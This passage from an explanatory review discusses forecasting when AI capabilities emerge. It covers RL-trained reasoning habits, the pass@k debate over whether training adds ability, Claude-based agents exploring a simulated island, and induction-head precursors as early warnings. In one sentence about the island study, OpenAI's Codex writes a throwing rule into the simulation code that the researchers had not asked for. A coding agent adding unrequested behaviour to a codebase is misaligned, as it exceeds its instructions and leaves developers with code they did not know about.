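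Changes in individual habits were harder to predict than the overall improvement. When Llama started with all four habits, training strengthened backtracking and verification and suppressed subgoal setting and working backwards. But each of the suppressed habits survived when Llama started with only that habit and backtracking. Whether a habit lasts therefore seems to depend on what else the model can do, and a forecaster who measured each habit separately would miss this.

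A model can also keep a habit after it stops expressing it in words. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Someone counting such phrases would have concluded that it checked its work less, although it was still testing candidates.

Gandhi and colleagues expect the principle to hold beyond Countdown, but suspect that other tasks, such as programming or creative writing, will favour other habits. A fair test would be to measure the habits in a dozen untried base models, publish a predicted ranking of how much each model will gain from training, and only then train them.

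### Does training add ability or bring it out?

If training can only strengthen what a model already does, R1-Zero's reflection may not have been new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 2,048 responses per problem from a base model that had received no reinforcement learning. Some of its correct solutions to the hardest AIME problems contained long chains of reasoning that included reflection. A habit that seems new in a trained model may therefore have been rare in the base model and become common through training.

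Yue and colleagues asked whether training lets models solve problems they could not solve before. Their measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Which model scores higher can depend on $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem. For example, a base model might solve problem A 5% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training might raise A to 90% but reduce B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 3.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both, and the trained model still solves only A.

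The experiments repeatedly showed that trained models did better with one attempt, but that their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard school-level problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had answered. Programming problems, where guessing is almost useless, gave similar results.

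Some researchers conclude that current training makes models find solutions more reliably without giving them new kinds of reasoning, and often narrows the range of problems they can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could widen that range.

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has only a 23% chance of solving it in 256 attempts. Were training to raise its success rate to 90%, researchers could disagree about whether the ability was new or had been there all along, depending on how they define "new". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Their argument relies on base models succeeding within about 1,000 attempts, which is a practical number to run. The rise from 0.1% to 90% matters under either definition to someone who needs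 to know what a deployed model will do.

The dispute was still open in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, published that June, defends the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model when training uses a curriculum, in which the order or difficulty of the problems changes as the model learns.

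A curriculum could plausibly matter because training on easier problems can make each step of a harder one more reliable. Suppose a hard problem takes three steps, and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, so direct training almost never has a success to reinforce. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate on each step to 50%, the model solves the hard problem 12.5% of the time. The base model could already do each step occasionally, but even 1,000 attempts would almost certainly not have produced a full solution.

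The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Yue and colleagues restricted theirs to the methods of early 2025 and to openly available models of up to 32 billion parameters. They suggested that continued scaling, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found. If they are right about training on a fixed set of problems, a forecaster can list nearly everything such training could bring out by sampling the base model a few hundred times. In open-ended training, where each stage prepares the model for the next, that list would cover only what the beginning of training could bring out.

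### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, MIT researchers Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to an open-ended setting. They placed 13 agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours, with no task or reward. The island had 12 cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire. Each agent received a text description of its surroundings and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

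Every hour the island returned to its original state and the agent lost its memory of the session, except for notes it had saved in files. Its weights never changed, so anything it learned had to be in those notes.

Cloos and colleagues raised several possibilities for what the agents would do, including inactivity, repetition, and the endless pursuit of one invented goal, but did not publish a forecast or give probabilities. They deliberately hid one effect for the agents to discover. If an agent throws the rock hard enough, the impact creates more cubes. Almost all the agents discovered this.

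The agents also built towers, laid out patterns and constellations, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Eight climbed the Spire. One of the others spent most of its time drawing pictures with cubes and never got onto a raised platform. Early on, it had noted as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and advised its future self not to waste time trying.

Six agents discovered that a block thrown in the middle of a jump gains the jump's speed and flies much higher, which the designers didn't know was possible. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had written this rule into the island's code, although the researchers hadn't asked for it. Like the shortcut behind box surfing, the rule was plainly visible in the code.

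One agent then tested its explanation that a block takes on the thrower's motion. If that were true, a throw made while falling should rise less than one made from the ground, and it did. This is clearer evidence of hypothesis testing than AdA's scores provided. Other agents were less careful. One attributed the ring's long flights to its aerodynamic shape, although the simulator doesn't model aerodynamics.

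### What the agents could do afterwards

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four tasks on the same island, with an hour for each. They gave the same tasks to 13 otherwise identical agents with empty notes.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Agents new to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
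| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | Similar overall, but two managed only 4 blocks | Similar overall, and all managed more than 4 |

The samples are small, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 8 and 2 in about 4% of such comparisons. But the researchers also edited the notes of three agents and tested each version five times. When they deleted every mention of making cubes with the rock, one agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, another agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire. A third agent built taller columns after they deleted its false belief that blocks stack better when thrown than when placed.

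This is much clearer transfer than OpenAI found when it gave its hide-and-seek agents new tasks. The comparison favours the island agents, though, because their tasks used the same island and their knowledge was in plain English. The experiment also shows only that experience helped, not that free play in particular did, since agents that had spent 30 hours on assigned tasks or a fixed programme of experiments might have done as well or better.

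It is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the instructions. The main agents received a file describing them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Five more agents ran without this file and with shorter instructions, and the range of their activities was not clearly different. But these five kept the template for their notes, which has a label for hypotheses and a prompt to state what evidence would confirm or refute each one. That is close to a request for experiments, so an empty notebook would make a better control.

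The choice of model mattered more. Under the full instructions, five agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern. A forecast based only on the island and the instructions would have been badly wrong for some of these models, and watching each model for an hour first would have improved it.

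Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026), a French press report, quotes an outside reaction from Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Yiu was impressed but thought there was still not enough evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour. Forecasting behaviour doesn't require that evidence, but having it would make it much safer to predict that the same agents would experiment in an unfamiliar world without a template that encourages it.

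### The same capability at different times

A forecaster can know that a capability will probably appear without knowing when. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the timing in Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved many checkpoints during training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs per size, each with a different random seed, which sets the network's initial weights.

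One test was to continue a repeated sequence. After the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model should predict 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. In those that did, the ability appeared abruptly, at very different points in training in different runs. All ten models trained at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Tests of other simple abilities, such as completing a pattern, gave similar results.

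An ability can seem to appear suddenly because of how it is measured. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes a long dispute over whether sudden abilities are a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing scores such as accuracy. Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability the model assigned to the right answer, which can rise gradually. That probability stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

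The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine which earlier words it draws on. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy. When the researchers forced up to 16 heads in the earlier checkpoint to attend as they would in the later one, most of the missing ability appeared immediately, which showed that learning where to attend had been the bottleneck.

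These results suggest that AdA's smooth scaling curves may not show how abilities appear in individual runs. If ten runs each acquire an ability suddenly but at different times, their average rises in small steps and looks gradual. The average can then be easy to forecast even if it is hard to predict when any one run will acquire the ability.

### A warning from inside the network

Forecasters can do better once a training run is under way. Gunner Howe's experiments on grokking in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* showed how easily a promising indicator can fail. In the same paper, Howe also predicted when small Transformers would acquire induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "B".

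Induction, which continues the sequence "A B ... A" with "B", needs two attention heads working together. One records which token came just before each position. The other uses this record to find the token that followed the earlier "A" and copies it. The first head forms before the second, so its appearance can serve as a warning that induction may follow.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted the order in which the models acquired induction almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the model's overall prediction error predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened.

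A forecast of "975 steps after the warning", give or take 150 steps, then passed two blind tests on new kinds of run and was right for 19 of 20 models. But the fixed delay did not hold in general. In further experiments, halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network, more than doubled the delay.

The warning came at a roughly constant fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 0.843 across 80 runs. Howe found this figure after seeing the data, so it needed a separate test. Under the new rule, induction should appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the warning, so a warning at step 5,000 would give a forecast of steps 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed the rule in advance and applied it to five runs at an untried learning rate. Induction appeared within the forecast range in all five, though that is a small sample.

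The proportional rule is more general than the fixed delay but less precise. In the original 30 runs, a forecaster who knew only the range of past dates would have predicted an interval of 1,750 steps. The fixed delay narrows that to 300 steps, a gain of about 2.5 bits if the dates are evenly spread. The proportional rule narrows it to nearly 1,400 steps in a typical run, a gain of only about a third of a bit. It is most useful when there are no past runs to go by.

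### Randomness before the run, warning during it

Baherwani and colleagues' randomness and Howe's forecasts don't contradict each other, because they concern different moments. Let $T$ be the step at which an ability appears and $S$ the step at which the warning comes. The total variation in $T$ across seeds splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[T\mid S]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid S)\big].$$

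Before training, a forecaster faces all of $\mathrm{Var}(T)$. After the warning, only the variation in $T$ that remains for a given $S$ matters, and in Howe's runs it was small. Most of the random variation came from how long the first head took to form. The warning can't help predict that time because it comes only once the head has formed, about five-sixths of the way to the event.

Howe's runs were also an easy test, because the slowest in the original group took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. In Baherwani and colleagues' smaller models, some seeds never acquired the ability. Howe also included runs in which induction could not form, because the data contained no repetition or the network had only one layer. These runs show how often the warning occurs when success is impossible, but not how often it occurs when induction is possible and the run is merely unlucky.

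Howe devised an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself. In ten runs where induction was blocked, the warning of induction still appeared every time. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same moment removed all ten false alarms, but devising that fix took an understanding of how induction works.

For most capabilities, nobody has that understanding. Induction is among the best-studied mechanisms in language models, and researchers knew its precursor before Howe began. No one has identified the heads that must form before a model starts to backtrack, or before an agent starts testing its own explanations. A developer of a very large model usually has only one run, with no similar runs for calibrating a rule and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms.

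The habits that Gandhi and colleagues measured might serve as a cruder precursor. Researchers could prepare 30 copies of a small model with different rates of backtracking, train each on Countdown, and record when its accuracy starts to rise sharply. If the initial rate predicted when this happened, forecasters could get a warning from a model's answers without knowing which attention heads produce the backtracking. Researchers should also give some copies examples of backtracking that never helps, to test whether the habit alone can cause a false alarm.
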